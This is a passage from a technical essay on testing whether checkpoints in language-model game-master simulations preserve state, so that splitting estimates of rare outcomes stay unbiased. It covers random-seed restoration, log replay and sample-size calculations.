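The user can also choose to restore the random-number generator, and an example in the documentation shows why this is useful. The example simulates an epidemic among 1,000 people for 1,500 steps, once without a break and once in two parts with a save after step 499. When the second part used fresh random numbers, the average relative difference between the two runs was 7% for the number of susceptible people, 23% for the infectious and 13% for the recovered. These differences don't show whether the checkpoint is complete, because two unbroken runs with different random numbers would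 also differ. When the generator was restored, the two runs gave identical results.

The package's test file, *tests/testthat/test-checkpoint.R*, checks that two runs resumed from the same state differ under the default setting, and that they match each other and an unbroken run when the generator is restored. It also confirms that if a simulation has a named variable that the saved state lacks, the package resumes without an error and gives that variable an empty value to restore from. Splitting software should stop instead, because resuming could hide an omission from the saved state.

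Concordia makes some random choices itself, in addition to the randomness in the language model's text. One of its functions gets ten possible answers from the model and picks one at random, and since version 1.8.3 its simulations have accepted a seed. If every restored run were rebuilt with the same seed, the model would still generate new text, but Concordia might repeat the same choices, such as picking the third answer out of ten. Each branch therefore needs a new seed.

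Researchers using a commercial language model usually can't reproduce its random draws. *RippleCP* could not control the seed of its coding agents, and found that the difference between a pair of runs could change sign when the comparison was repeated. It repeated the unstable comparisons and kept every result. An exact test of a game-master checkpoint has to remove the model's randomness some other way.

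### Saving twice and replaying the log

The test that needs the least computation is to save a run, restore it, save it again immediately and compare the two files. This requires no model calls and detects variables that the program saves but doesn't load, memories that it restores in a different order, and duplicates that it drops when loading.

However, this test can't find anything that the program never saved. If *get_state* omits the inspector's promise, the promise is missing from both files, so the files still match. A stricter version compares every variable of every component in the restored simulation with the original while both are in memory. That would find the missing promise, but not state held by an outside service.

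Some differences are harmless. SPROUT checked whether 248 coding runs had passed through a state that was already saved. Comparing complete histories matched 2 runs, while comparing fingerprints of the files on disk matched 91. Timestamps, process numbers and the names of temporary folders made otherwise equal histories look different. Researchers should decide beforehand which fields may differ, so that they don't later dismiss a real loss as harmless.

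The second test uses the log of an unbroken run that passed through the level.

1. Restore the checkpoint from that level, along with the local random-number generator.
2. Continue the restored run, but answer each model call with the reply recorded in the log.
3. Compare every prompt, and the settings sent with it, with the logged one.
4. Stop at the first difference, since the recorded replies no longer fit the prompts after that.

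A run restarted from a complete checkpoint should produce the same prompts as the original run, word for word, if it gets the same replies and the same local draws. The first difference usually shows which component lost part of its state. The test needs no new replies from the language model, so the researcher can run it on every log.

One log isn't enough, because only a fifth of the entry states at level three contain the inspector's promise, so a single run would have an 80% chance of missing the loss. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the promise, and 299 runs for a fact present in 1% of entry states.

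Even then, the promise may never enter a prompt, because in most logged runs the company doesn't issue a false report, and the game master may have no reason to retrieve its information about the inspector. The replay follows only the path the run took. It also can't detect a change in the language model or its server, because it never calls them. *SecondChance* notes that a replay can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the checkpoint, for example when a command depends on the network.

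### Comparing restored and unbroken runs

The third test measures what matters for the estimate, which is whether restored runs reach the next level as often as unbroken ones. Let $p_u$ be the probability for unbroken runs and $p_r$ the probability for restored runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the comparison needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_u(1-p_u)+p_r(1-p_r)\big]}{(p_u-p_r)^2}$$

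independent runs. For the last step at the water company, where $p_u$ is 0.10, the formula gives:

| Fault in the checkpoint | Restored probability | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Always loses the inspector's promise | 0.01 | 100 |
| Redraws the promise at a general rate of 2% | 0.019 | 130 |
| Always loses the engineer's letter | 0.19 | 240 |
| Loses the promise in 37% of cases | 0.067 | 1,100 |
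| Lowers the probability by a fifth | 0.08 | 3,200 |
| Loses the promise in 19% of cases | 0.083 | 4,500 |

The formula is approximate, and because the first row has so few failures, an exact test would need closer to 120 runs per arm.

A small fault therefore takes many runs to find, and it can still matter. If each of the three restores lowered the probability of the next step by a fifth, the final estimate would be $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the true value. But even at level one, which a tenth of the runs reach, 3,200 unbroken continuations would take 32,000 runs from the opening, more than twice the 14,400 partial runs the whole estimate needs in the ideal case.

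The unbroken arm limits the test because each unbroken run supplies only one continuation. When a run reaches the level, its full state exists only inside the running program. Getting a second continuation would require copying that state, and the copy would depend on the checkpoint being tested. A hundred unbroken continuations therefore need a hundred runs that each reached the level. A checkpoint can supply as many restored runs as the budget allows, but extra restored runs help only a little. Even if the researcher knew the restored probability exactly, telling 0.10 from 0.08 would still take about half as many unbroken runs as before.

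Fixed effort already produces most of the runs needed for the coarser check. With 1,000 runs per level, about 100 reach level one, and the procedure then starts 1,000 restored runs from their entry states. The researcher only has to let the original 100 continue after saving their states. At Concordia's price of nearly 10 dollars for a full run, continuing them would cost less than 1,000 dollars.

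Later levels are harder to test. Only one run in a thousand reaches level three from the opening, so 100 unbroken runs would take 100,000 starts. It is more practical to use runs that were restored at level two and have continued without a break since. These test the restore at level three fairly, but they can't detect a fact lost at an earlier level, because it is missing from both arms. Many of the runs also share ancestors, so they should come from several separate repetitions of the procedure.

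If a fact lost at level one affects only the last step, the researcher would have to follow both arms from level one to the end to detect the loss. The two arms might then have failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, and telling them apart takes about 10,600 continuations per arm, or 106,000 starting runs.

Planting a fact requires far fewer runs. The researcher can write the inspector's promise into the game master's memory in a test scene, save the scene, and compare unbroken runs with restored ones. A prepared scene is useful for checking whether the software preserves the promise, though it is a poor basis for estimating the failure probability. The contrast is now between 0.46 and 0.01, so about 15 runs per arm are enough. Each unbroken run can start by building the same scene from scratch, which avoids the shortage of entry states. This tests only the kinds of memory that the researcher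 thinks to plant.

Saving can change the uninterrupted run. The Institute for Disease Modeling documents an epidemic simulator that deletes recovered people from the running model when it saves a snapshot, to keep the file small, so users must not continue the original run afterwards. This wouldn't affect fixed-effort splitting, which stops every run at the level, but adaptive splitting and this test both let some runs continue. Saving and restoring a state, and comparing the live simulation before and after the save, would reveal the problem.

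Restores that crash can also bias the estimate, even if every successful restore is perfect. SecondChance separately counts cases where the model's server rejects the restored history before the model can act. If restores with long memory banks crash more often, and the program replaces them with other entry states picked at random, runs with long memories will get too few continuations. The program should instead retry the same checkpoint until it loads.

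A comparison that finds no difference may have used too few runs. If 10 of 100 restored runs and 10 of 100 unbroken runs reach the next level, the 95% interval for the difference in probability is about ±0.083. If the unbroken probability is 0.10, the restored probability could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.18, a range that rules out a tenfold loss but not a fivefold one.

### Comparing with direct sampling at a commoner level

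The fourth test checks the whole procedure, including the weights, the random numbers and the handling of runs that skip levels. The researcher picks an event common enough to count directly. At the water company this could be level two, which one run in a hundred reaches. Direct sampling with 10,000 runs would produce about 100 such cases, giving a relative error of 10%. Splitting with 1,000 runs from the opening and 1,000 from level one would give a relative error of about 13% in the ideal case.

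With these errors combined, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a discrepancy of about 47% or more. It would detect a program that mishandled ties or lost most of its successful runs, but probably not one whose estimate was off by a fifth. Nearly all of the 10,000 runs would continue to the end of the story without reaching level two, so they would cost close to $100,000 in Concordia, or $6,500 in the framework of Gong and colleagues.

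A correct result at level two doesn't test the restores at levels two and three, so the checkpoint could still lose a promise that the inspector makes after level two. One way to test every restore is to change the story so that the failure is common. If the mayor pressures everyone from the first scene, perhaps one run in a hundred ends in a false report, and both methods can estimate that probability. However, the altered story may depend on different hidden facts, so the checkpoint could still lose something in the original.

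The difference between restored and unbroken runs disappears if every run goes through the same loading process. Cyclus is a simulator whose agents must record their whole internal state and restore it exactly. According to Cyclus' *Initialization and Restart*, the simulator writes the user's input to a database and then starts every simulation from there, so new and restarted runs use the same code.

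A game-master simulation could save and reload itself at the end of every turn, even in direct sampling. This would probably add little time, since RippleCP took about 4 seconds to save a coding agent's checkpoint and 10 to restore it, while one action in Concordia took about 86 seconds. Anything the checkpoint omits would then be missing from every run, and splitting would give an unbiased estimate for the simulation with those omissions. If the game master's memory were omitted, the researcher would probably notice within a few turns, because the story would stop making sense. A smaller omission could go unnoticed and change the probability being estimated.
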